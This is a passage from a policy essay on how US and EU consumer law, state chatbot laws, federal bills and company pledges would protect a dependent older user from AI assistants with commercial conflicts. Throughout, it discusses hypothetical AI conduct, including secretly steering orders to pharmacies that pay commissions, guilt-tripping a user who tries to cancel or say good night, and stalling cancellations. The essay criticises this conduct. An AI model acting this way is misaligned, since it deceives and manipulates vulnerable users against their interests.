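In each of these cases, someone with no share in the profits could also obtain the records. The FCA had data on premiums and claims, and prosecutors in Vermont had Practice Fusion's contracts. But payees and guardians also have to keep records, so access isn't enough. The Social Security region with only four undecided allegations had the same rules and computer system as the other nine. The difference seems to be that its staff asked for a list of old cases.

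Protections also worked better when compliance was easy to check. An inspector can find out whether Apple asked for consent before a charge, or whether an independent reviewer approved an alert before it appeared. It is much harder to determine whether a guardian acted in someone's best interests, and a court with thousands of files may never examine the question.

The law may be less able to protect Ruth than these successes suggest. The annuities were large purchases, the children's charges appeared on their parents' bills, and the insurers' figures showed that the product paid out six pence in the pound. It would be much harder to detect a provider that takes $3 here and $4 there through an assistant that usually gives good advice. Stricter rules may also reduce the number of providers, as the 16% drop in broker firms suggests. A retired person who loses one broker can probably find another,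 but someone in Ruth's position may find it harder to replace a provider that decides she is no longer worth serving.

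## What do consumer law and the new chatbot laws require?

Ruth's provider can break the law even if it isn't a fiduciary. Consumer law already forbids companies from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly, which in principle would cover many hidden commissions. Since 2025, American states have added laws written for chatbots, but these mostly protect children and hardly affect how providers earn money.

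### Two American tests

The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Leaving something out can be deceptive too. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

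If Ruth's assistant tells her it has found the best pharmacy when it has really picked the one that pays her provider $3 an order, that is probably deceptive. In 2020 LendEDU, a student loan comparison website, paid $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it called its rankings objective while selling places in them. Deception is harder to prove if the assistant places the order without claiming anything. The FTC would have to argue that someone who says "get my tablets" reasonably assumes that nobody is paying to influence the choice.

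A clear notice would usually defeat a deception charge, even though experiments with human advisers found that disclosure can make advice worse. Ruth's memory may do little to support the charge. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as older people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. But Ruth's provider sells its assistant to everyone, so it could argue that an ordinary adult would have noticed the label.

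The unfairness test depends less on what Ruth understood. Overpaying by $4 a week is a small injury, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people. If 500,000 customers each overpay by $4 a week, they lose $104 million a year. Customers can hardly avoid a loss they can't see. The provider would answer that commissions keep the subscription cheap. And if the pharmacy that pays the commission charges no more than any other, the arrangement causes no injury and isn't unfair, though a fiduciary would still owe Ruth the $3.

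Emotional pressure is harder to fit into these tests. Suppose Ruth tries to cancel and the assistant says it will be lonely without her. If she then keeps paying $20 a month, the FTC can cite those payments as the injury. If she only stays up talking for another hour, the FTC's case is much weaker, because its 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The same statement lists undue influence over highly susceptible people among the things that make an injury hard to avoid, which would help Ruth in a case about money.

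### Amazon Prime's cancellation maze

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and streaming. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled people without their clear consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

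Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. Of the total, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each. Amazon also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel it.

The FTC relied mainly on a 2010 law on online subscriptions. The law requires sellers to disclose the terms before they take billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. It covers a monthly plan for an AI assistant as well as Prime.

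Anyone could count the clicks in Amazon's cancellation process, and the FTC also had internal messages, including one in which unwanted subscriptions were called "an unspoken cancer". An assistant can delay a customer in different words each time, so an investigator would need the conversation transcripts. The provider might also have a working cancel button on a settings page that Ruth never opens. Because she does everything by voice, cancelling is simple for her only if the assistant does it when she asks.

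### Europe's rule on vulnerable consumers

European law gives more weight to Ruth's condition. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer. They judge it by its effect on an average member of a clearly identifiable group if that group is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, and the company could reasonably have foreseen this. This applies even if the company did not target the group.

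Offering the same vitamins again two days after a purchase would mislead few people with a good memory, but it could easily mislead people with mild cognitive impairment. A provider whose records show many duplicate orders would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this.

The directive bans companies outright from showing search results without clearly disclosing whether anyone paid for a higher place in them. A list of pharmacies in an assistant's answer looks much like a list of search results. If the assistant orders without showing a list, authorities would probably have to use the more general rule against hiding information that a customer needs.

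The directive also forbids aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure someone in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed choice. Authorities can consider whether the company exploited a misfortune it knew about and whether it put up onerous barriers to ending a contract. An assistant that brings up a widow's dead husband when she tries to cancel would be a strong case. European law therefore covers emotional pressure better than the FTC's unfairness test does, though the pressure still has to affect a decision about a purchase or contract.

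### The EU AI Act's ban

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority has to establish three things:

1. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
2. Its aim or its effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour.
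3. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

The provider doesn't have to intend any of this, so an assistant that became manipulative through training on engagement metrics could also be covered. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

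The third condition is the main obstacle in Ruth's case. The Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, but a regulator may still not consider $208 a year in extra grocery costs significant. Significant harm would be easier to show if the assistant persuaded her to replace her tablets with a herbal tonic. Loneliness alone does not meet the first condition, according to the guidelines, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness could fall under a separate ban on manipulative techniques, but that ban also requires significant harm.

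The Commission has been preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on matters such as manipulative design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text, so the law is unlikely to bind any provider for at least a year or two.

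### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies test for harm, especially to children, and how they make money from engagement. The FTC uses such orders for research, not to accuse companies of wrongdoing.

In February 2026, the Senate Special Committee on Aging asked the FTC to extend its inquiry to older and disabled people, and requested a briefing by the end of that month. The senators pointed out that the FTC's resolution authorising the inquiry names "children and the elderly" as vulnerable. Yet the order groups everyone aged 25 or older together.

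The FTC does not appear to have published any findings. That is not unusual, since a similar inquiry into social media took from December 2020 to September 2024. Without waiting for the FTC, Senators Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to leading AI companies in July 2026. Kelly said they were asking whether the companies even knew how many older adults used their products, according to his office's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*.

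### What the states have enacted

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, and Hawaii was about to follow (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*). The laws have a similar structure. A few rules cover all users, typically requiring a chatbot to identify itself as AI and respond safely to talk of self-harm. Other protections cover only minors.

The table compares four of these laws. It draws on MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* for California and New York, and on IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* for Washington's limits on manipulation.

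| | All users | Minors only | Direct limits on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | AI notice, self-harm protocol | Reminder every three hours, limits on sexual content | None |
| New York's companion law (2025) | AI notice at the start and every three hours, self-harm protocol | None | None |
| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | AI notice, self-harm protocol | More frequent reminders, ban on manipulative ways of keeping users engaged | No soliciting of gifts or in-app purchases |
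| Oregon SB 1546 (2026) | AI notice, self-harm protocol | Extra safeguards | None |

Of these rules, only Washington's directly limits a source of income, and it applies only to minors. It doesn't stop a companion app from soliciting purchases in this way from a 79-year-old who has forgotten that she bought the same extra last week.

California and New York have since passed stricter laws, again for minors. California's new law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires the company to alert parents if it detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts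 ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Are children better protected than impaired adults?

Under the chatbot laws, Ruth gets regular reminders that she is talking to a machine, and a crisis referral if she mentions suicide. The reminders might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, whose chatbot told him it was a real woman. But Ruth already knows that her assistant is software, and she can't learn from the reminders who pays for its recommendations.

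Bills that have not passed follow the same pattern. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* listed more than 80 state bills in May 2026 and described only three as protecting all people or all users. The campaign group compiled the list to track protections for children, so the list may understate what the bills do for adults. It includes a Virginia bill to curb emotional dependence in users of any age, which legislators have postponed until 2027. Public Citizen also lists a new Tennessee law that bans training chatbots to be manipulative, which may protect adults too.

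General consumer law narrows the gap. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. Adults don't need a chatbot law to bring that kind of claim, but someone has to discover the deception first.

The difference is partly practical, because a company can check a user's age but nobody has a comparable check for cognitive impairment. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York will require companies to offer several ways to check age. Few adults would want a chatbot company to test their memory. Many people also think, reasonably, that adults should be free to make choices that children can't.

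Neither reason justifies leaving adults unprotected from hidden payments or from chatbots that make them feel guilty for saying goodbye. A rule can cover all users without testing anyone's memory or taking away a choice that an adult would miss.

Senators Kelly and Jim Justice introduced the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in July. Despite its title, its main rules would cover users of every age. Providers would have to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from urging people to keep talking after they try to leave, or from using guilt or fear to keep them. They would also have to prevent designs that exploit "age-related cognitive limitations or impairments", a phrase that may not cover a 40-year-old with a brain injury. The bill expressly allows chatbots meant to reduce loneliness or provide "benign companionship".

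The bill would sharply limit what providers do with conversations about medicine or money, but it has no rule on commissions. Each knowing or reckless violation could cost a company up to $50,000, but the FTC would usually have to give the company 60 days to fix a first violation.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The GUARD Act, a bill on age verification for chatbots, has got further, as the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in the spring, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026).

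### A ban on ads based on conversations

Other proposals would restrict the provider's business more directly. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that any state could adopt, would prohibit providers from using a person's conversations to decide whether to show her an ad, which product to advertise, or how to present it. The rule covers users of all ages. It would apparently outlaw ChatGPT's current ads, since OpenAI chooses them by the topic of the conversation, but it would allow ads unrelated to what the user said.

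The bill also bars emotional profiling, which means processing someone's data to infer her emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities beyond what is necessary for something she expressly requested. Safety checks are exempt, so Ruth's provider could watch for signs of a crisis, but couldn't label her "lonely in the evenings" and use the label to sell her an upgrade.

Two gaps remain. Winters and colleagues define an advertisement as a statement or picture displayed in exchange for payment, so an assistant that silently orders from the pharmacy that pays $3 may not have displayed one. Every provider would also have to assess and publish the risk that users become emotionally dependent, but the requirement to switch off the features responsible would cover only minors. A provider could report each quarter that its evening conversations make older people dependent and lawfully leave those conversations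 unchanged.

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 9 July 2026. It would require monthly risk assessments and let individuals sue, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that helped write the model bill. The federal bill does not appear to have moved beyond committee.

### North Carolina's duty of loyalty

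North Carolina state senator Jim Burgin has twice proposed a duty of loyalty for chatbots, in SB 624 (2025) and SB 963 (2026). Both bills forbid a company to process data or design chatbots "in ways that significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". This rule closely resembles the narrower duty that Richards and Hartzog proposed for privacy law.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026) requires a company that offers a companion chatbot to have reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and to put users' wellbeing ahead of its own interest in engagement or retention. The company may not use data or design to influence people towards results against their interests. These rules protect adults as much as children, and they would cover Ruth's evening conversations, which a duty limited to delegated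 tasks would not.

The earlier bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2025), is nearly identical on loyalty. Neither bill seems close to passing. The state senate referred SB 963 to its rules committee in May 2026, and North Carolina was not among the 11 states that Eichen and Leong counted in June.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals with assistants that act for people on large online platforms. Warner's office (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

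Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. It is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. He had released a discussion draft on 29 June, and DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) correctly described it two days later as not yet introduced. Genasci Smith and colleagues still called the bill a discussion draft in August, after he had introduced it.

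Under the Senate draft from June, an agent may not manage a user's purchases or accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes her foreseeable harm, or goes against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It may use her data only for the services she has delegated, never for advertising or profiling. Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive these duties. The bill as introduced keeps non-waivable duties of this kind, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

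The ban on waivers would help Ruth because she couldn't lose the protection by tapping "accept" and forgetting about it. The penalties could also be large, since the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. At the FTC's 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, a scheme that affected 10,000 people could in theory lead to penalties of more than $530 million.

The draft's rule against self-dealing doesn't clearly cover the provider, the party that would collect any commissions. The rule forbids benefits to "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software. A judge would probably read the rule to include the provider, which must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

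It is also unclear how the duties would apply to a platform's own agent, such as Alexa for Shopping. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill assumes people will get their agents from third parties. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner makes a first foray into agentic AI regulation* suggests that third-party agents could help people find better deals and get past manipulative designs. An independent assistant could have dealt with all fifteen options and cancelled Prime for Ruth.

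The table shows roughly how the four proposals would treat Ruth. The entries are readings of the bills, which no court has interpreted.

| | People-First model bill | North Carolina SB 963 | AI AGENT Act | Senior Chatbot Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads chosen from her conversations | Banned | Banned if they significantly conflict with her interests | Banned if the data comes from using the agent | Mostly banned |
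| Secret $3 commission, same price | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on her reasonable expectations | Allowed |
| Secret $3 commission, pharmacy $5 dearer | Possibly allowed if the agent just orders | Banned if the conflict is significant | Banned | Allowed |
| Guilt when she says good night | Allowed for adults | Probably banned | Probably not covered | Banned |

### Free speech

Providers can argue that the First Amendment protects their chatbots' output. Many proposals require reports about certain kinds of user speech or repeated notices during conversations, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that these requirements may raise constitutional questions. Courts have not settled how far the protection goes. At an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat a companion chatbot's output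 as protected speech.

Rules about money are easier to defend under the First Amendment. A ban on commissions regulates a payment, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. A ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes is more open to challenge, because whether the company has broken it depends on what the chatbot says. Legislators who want a law to survive in court should therefore start with payments and the use of data, which the enacted state laws mostly don't regulate.

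### Vague standards

Companies can fairly complain that they don't know what "best interests" means. North Carolina's bills define the term as the interests affected when a user entrusts a company with data, labour or attention, which could be almost anything. The company would have to guess whether talking for two hours on a Sunday evening is in Ruth's best interests, and might end the conversation to be safe.

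The usual reply is that courts regularly apply broad standards, such as "unfair" and "reasonable care". North Carolina's bills also cover only significant conflicts and list more specific duties. Companies can, however, design around precise rules, as the model bill's definition of an advertisement shows. It seems best to combine the two, with flat bans on the clearest abuses and a broader standard for practices the bans don't anticipate.

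### Compliance costs

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, which warns of fragmented requirements. However, Eichen and Leong find the enacted laws more alike than different. Companies that license a chatbot from someone else may know little about how it works but still face damages and class actions, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

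Some rules would cost providers much more than others. A provider can comply with a ban on commissions by not taking any, but North Carolina's SB 963 would require a licence for any chatbot that deals substantially with health information, and the licence holder would have to show in peer-reviewed controlled trials that the chatbot is effective. Such trials would produce evidence that is badly lacking, but they could also keep small providers out and leave Ruth without help with her medicine.

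The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Relying less on advertising would remove some conflicts of interest, but people who can't afford a subscription might lose their free assistant.

### Will Congress override the states?

A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Supporters of a single federal law can argue that it would spare companies from having to follow dozens of state laws and would protect people in states that have passed none.

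If Congress overrode the state chatbot laws without replacing them, children would lose the most, because those laws do so little for impaired adults. The greater danger for Ruth is an override broad enough to reach the general consumer protection laws that the eight states are using against OpenAI. A federal duty of care wouldn't fully make up for losing those laws, because a careful provider could still take commissions.

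## Which commitments would stop a company from steering dependent users?

Ruth's provider could promise now, without waiting for Congress, to take no commissions, to keep advertisers' payments from influencing its answers, or to stop choosing pharmacies for her. These promises match Lange's three responses to a conflict of interest: eliminate it, neutralise it, or stop the activity. A company that eliminates a conflict gives up income and may be tempted to bring that income back under another name. Neutralising the conflict lets the company keep the income, but users have to trust that the money makes no difference.

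### Refusing the money

A provider could refuse all ads, commissions and referral fees for dependent users. It would then have no reason to prefer one outside shop to another, although it would still want to keep those users subscribed and to sell them any goods of its own.

The easiest way around this promise is to rename the payment. A supermarket chain that can't pay $3 an order could buy a yearly "data partnership" instead, with both companies understanding that the money is for orders. So the promise has to cover any benefit from any business whose goods the assistant can choose. A provider that is also a shop needs a separate rule, because it pays itself no commission. For example, the assistant might buy the provider's own goods only if the user names them or they are the cheapest match.

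Promising not to show ads to dependent users would still cost OpenAI little, because its advertising business is young. ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year at the end of August 2026. If one user in fifty were dependent and brought in as much ad revenue as the average user, the promise would have cost about $20 million a year. On OpenAI's forecast for 2030, it would cost $2 billion that year.

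A flat fee could replace lost commissions, but it saves users money only when steering costs them more than it earns the provider. Suppose a shop pays Ruth's provider 5% of her $64 weekly order, and the same food costs $60 elsewhere. The provider earns about $166 a year, and Ruth overpays by $208. She would be $42 better off if she paid the provider the $166 herself and bought the cheaper food. But if the other shop were only $1 a week cheaper, switching would save her just $52, and the fee would leave her $114 worse off.

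Actual fees can also be higher than Ruth's losses. PPC Land lists ChatGPT Plus, the cheapest plan without ads, at $20 a month, or $240 a year. The provider can also earn more from a flat fee by tightening usage limits or making it hard to cancel.

### When a public body pays

If a public body or an insurer pays the fee, people with little money can have an assistant without ads. New York State agreed in 2022 to give more than 800 older residents ElliQ, a companion device that starts conversations and reminds people to take their medicine, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York program will provide companion robot ElliQ to hundreds*. Hoodline (2026) reported that the state was still supplying it free through local agencies in March 2026, though only in English and to people with Wi-Fi.

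Some residents benefited. Fortune (2023) describes a grieving woman who doubted she would have coped without ElliQ. When she fell at home, the device responded to her call by phoning her neighbour and then her daughter.

According to Lifewire, ElliQ typically cost consumers $250 plus $30 a month, and the state did not disclose what it paid. At the consumer price, 800 devices would have cost $488,000 in the first year. Public money on this scale can make ads and commissions unnecessary, but the contract still has to forbid them, or the provider could collect that income on top of the public money.

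The payer has its own interests. Greg Olsen, then acting director of New York's Office for the Aging, told WAMC (2023) that ElliQ was cost-effective compared with other efforts to help older people. If a government saves money when people manage alone, it benefits when the device keeps Ruth out of a nursing home, as she wants, but also when she stops asking for a home-care aide she needs. An insurer might want the assistant to suggest a cheaper drug, which is fine if the drug works as well. There is no evidence that New York has used ElliQ this way.

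The state and the manufacturer both want the programme to look successful. Olsen said it had reduced loneliness by 95%. On the ElliQ blog, the manufacturer explains this figure by saying that older adults used the device more than 30 times a day and that 75% of interactions related to improving their wellbeing, but neither number measures loneliness. The 95% could mean that average loneliness fell by that much, which would be a far larger effect than in the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, or that 95% of users said the device helped, which is closer to a satisfaction score. The programme's wellbeing data were also unpublished when ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reported them.

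High usage can help ElliQ's manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, win its next contract. Its chief executive called partnerships with states a strategic focus, and the company's *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) announced another in March 2026. So even a provider without advertisers may want people to talk for longer if the government paying for the device treats conversation as proof of success. A state could avoid this by paying for independently measured results, but good measurements are still scarce. In October 2026, more than four years after New York's announcement, UTMB (2026), a Texas medical school, was still recruiting older adults for a study of ElliQ.

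The essay on Schneier on Security goes further and proposes "public AI", models that public agencies would build and offer to everyone. That would remove the company's interest in sales, but Ruth would then depend on a government for advice, including advice about the benefits it pays her. She could also lose her assistant if a legislature cut the budget, just as she could if a company closed.

### Keeping the money away from the advice

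A provider that keeps showing ads can run them on a separate system, so that the assistant has no information about who has paid when it answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), ChatGPT selects ads separately from writing its replies, though a language model uses the conversation to suggest suitable ads. This separation should keep the ads from affecting the replies.

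This separation could break down when a user asks about an ad. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a future format that would let people ask an ad questions before they buy. If the assistant that gives advice can also read that exchange, the ad could influence later answers, as drug ads did in the experiments with 12 models. The provider could also get around the promise by training the assistant on results that rise with ad revenue, such as how often people go on to shop. Separation costs the provider fairly little because it keeps its advertisers.

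A ban on commercial use of conversations would cost more, because it would reduce revenue from data and from targeted ads, and ads that match what someone has just asked are worth more than ads shown at random. OpenAI's promise is narrower. It says it never sells users' data to advertisers and keeps conversations private from them. Under its April 2026 privacy policy, it shares some cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners and receives purchase data from advertisers, according to The Keyword (2026). Neither practice necessarily breaks a promise not to sell data.

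OpenAI's terms also bar advertisers from uploading data about health, disability or financial distress, and require them to use data on their own customers, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026). It is unclear whether a shop's list of people who bought memory supplements counts as health data. A strong ban would also cover inferences. Otherwise, Ruth's provider could keep her conversations private and still sell access to people it has labelled "forgetful". The ban would have to allow useful checks, such as spotting duplicate orders.

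Providers could also keep engagement metrics out of training and staff pay. This would address the incentives created by ads, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which can bring in more money when people use an assistant more. OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but a company could keep that promise and still reward staff for the number of people who return every day. A better rule would forbid the company from training the model, choosing between versions or setting bonuses based on any measure of use that affects revenue. The company could still monitor these measures for signs of a fault, but it would lose a cheap and fast way to compare versions.

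Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from an assistant's answers give the company a reason to increase engagement. Lange is also cautious about neutralising this conflict, because current methods cannot reliably separate engagement from what the company trains the model to do.

### Lange's changes inside the company

Lange proposes separate teams, independent reviews and recorded reasons to protect decisions about users from commercial pressure. The company would also have to justify any choice that puts engagement first and make identifiable people responsible for its decisions.

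At Ruth's provider, the staff who negotiate with pharmacies would have no say in how the assistant ranks those pharmacies. If the ranking changed in April, a reviewer could see who changed it and why.

These measures apply to every source of revenue but don't remove any of them. Two separate teams may still report to an executive whose bonus depends on sales, and staff can make a decision for one reason and record a more respectable one afterward. A company can also choose a friendly reviewer. For reviews of how well a company monitors harm, Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial tie to the company, have access to its training data and cost estimates, and have the authority to publish what they find. Lange warns that companies may adopt such measures and claim to comply while the conflict remains. The measures also take time and money for salaries, which a large provider can spare more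 easily than a small one.

### Stopping the activity

A provider that can't keep its own interest out of a decision can promise to stop making that decision. Ruth's assistant could reorder only from the shop she named. The provider could then no longer earn a commission by steering her, but she would lose the chance of a better price elsewhere. A provider could evade the promise by letting a partner company choose, so the promise has to cover partners too.

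Goutbeek proposes that the EU restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. This would stop the ads while still letting people use the products for those purposes. But a company could market its AI companion as entertainment, and people also confide in general-purpose assistants. Goutbeek notes that many harms occur outside a product's intended use, so a rule based on how a company describes its product would not cover them.

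Ending the conversations altogether is the most certain way to stop an AI companion from exploiting a lonely person. It also takes away the companionship that person wanted, so it makes sense only after the provider's narrower measures have failed.

### Limits, contacts and a way out

Some protections give control to Ruth or to somebody she trusts. A spending limit restricts in-app purchases and purchases that earn the provider a commission. An $80 weekly limit on groceries would stop a $300 order, but it wouldn't stop her usual order from rising from $60 to $64. An alert when the price of her usual goods rises by more than 5% would catch that. The provider could avoid triggering the alert by raising prices slowly, unless the alert compares prices with last year's as well as last week's. Any limit also needs an exception for urgent medicine.

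A trusted contact, like the ones brokers ask their clients to name, can help if Ruth doesn't notice a problem. A provider is unlikely to report itself, so it could send the contact a monthly list of orders, prices and any payments it received, whether or not it suspects anything. Ruth would lose some privacy, and a niece who receives the list might be after her money. This also may not help isolated people, who may have nobody to name.

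An easy exit would weaken the provider's hold on subscribers. Lange would let users keep their history, in a portable form where possible, and give them a reasonable transition period after a major change. But a provider could comply by handing over a huge file that no rival product can read. Ruth would mainly need her list of medicines, payment dates and standing orders in a common format. Fraudsters would want the same file, so the provider would have to check who is asking for it.

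Lange would also require notice and an explanation before such a change. The same approach could apply to a shutdown, with 90 days' notice to Ruth and her contact, and reminders in case she forgets. A company that goes bankrupt may be unable to run the service for those 90 days, so it would need to set money aside in advance. If the service costs $20 a month per user, that would be $60 each.

### OpenAI's promises and its changing ad rules

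Under OpenAI's January principles, ads don't influence answers, conversations stay private, and users always have a way to avoid ads. OpenAI's rules about where ads can appear have changed much more than these principles have. The table is based on the January announcement and the change log in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| January | During the test, no ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics |
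| April | No automatic block on ads near medical, legal or financial advice |
| July | Clearer list of the health and finance products that approved advertisers can promote |
| August | Ads for legal services allowed in the US |
| September | OpenAI can refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | More detail on the conversations in which ads are not allowed |

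OpenAI tied its original restriction to the test and announced in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so the change in April didn't break an unconditional promise. But Southern points out that the company updated its February announcement three times, most recently in August, without correcting the statement that ads can't appear near sensitive or regulated topics. Someone who read only that page would have misunderstood the rules.

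Not every change favoured advertisers. In February, OpenAI listed past chats among the factors that determined which ads a user saw. At the end of August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ads were chosen based on the current conversation, not past chats or memories.

The November rules protect dependent users by barring ads from conversations that show loneliness, grief, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. But the protection doesn't carry over to a user's other conversations. Ruth shouldn't see an ad when she tells ChatGPT in the evening that she is lonely, but if she starts a new conversation about vitamins the next morning, she could see one for a dietary supplement, which approved US advertisers may promote.

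It is also uncertain how well the rules work. OpenAI relies mostly on automated review, and *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, doubts that a language model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tested, but Southern notes that these were shopping questions, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards failed.

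### Anthropic's promises

One reason Anthropic gives for its promise to keep Claude free of ads is that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on it. OpenAI's experience fits that prediction so far. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a larger visual format and more tools for measuring ads' effects.

Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it still has an interest in keeping customers. It also plans for Claude to handle purchases from start to finish. Its statement doesn't mention commissions, although they would conflict with its assurance that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. The company also reserves the option to change its approach, promising only to be open about its reasons if it does.

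Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, deals more directly with dependence. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Ruth would probably endorse letting an assistant order her groceries. If she relied on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

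The constitution also covers companies that build products on Claude. They can restrict what Claude does, and it should generally follow instructions that have a plausible business reason. But they can't turn it against its users' basic interests. Claude should never manipulate users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions, which would rule out making Ruth feel guilty for saying good night. A request to favour a pharmacy that pays commission but charges the same price is harder to classify.

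These are aims for a model's behaviour, and training may not achieve them. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiments, Claude 4.5 Opus, which predates the constitution, hardly ever promoted payday loans but didn't disclose the airline's sponsorship. The constitution doesn't restrict Anthropic's revenue or staff bonuses, and Anthropic expects to revise the document in important ways.

### What would make a promise binding?

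A promise on a company's website has some legal force. If Ruth's provider says it takes no commissions but secretly takes them, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. But the provider can usually withdraw the promise openly and start taking commissions the next day.

Putting the promise in a contract would help if the provider couldn't change the terms without Ruth's consent, but she would still have little reason to sue over $3. The contract could make the provider pay a fixed sum for every secret commission, but these commissions are hard to discover, so the sum would have to be many times the commission. Courts may refuse to enforce a contract term that looks like a punishment, so a penalty that large probably needs a statute.

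A corporate charter is a weaker safeguard than it may sound. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as profit. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025 and began showing ads a few months later. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty, but users can't. A charter would protect Ruth better if it banned commissions and required an independent body's consent to lift the ban.

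Regulation can prevent a company from withdrawing a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Until legislators act, a public buyer may have the most power to enforce such a promise. Unlike Ruth acting alone, a state that pays for hundreds of devices can write a ban on commissions into its contract, demand records and withhold payment if the provider breaks the ban.

### Should the company find out who is dependent?

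A provider can extend special protection to everyone or only to dependent users. If it protects only dependent users, it has to find out who they are, which may mean looking for signs of illness, loneliness or memory loss in their conversations.

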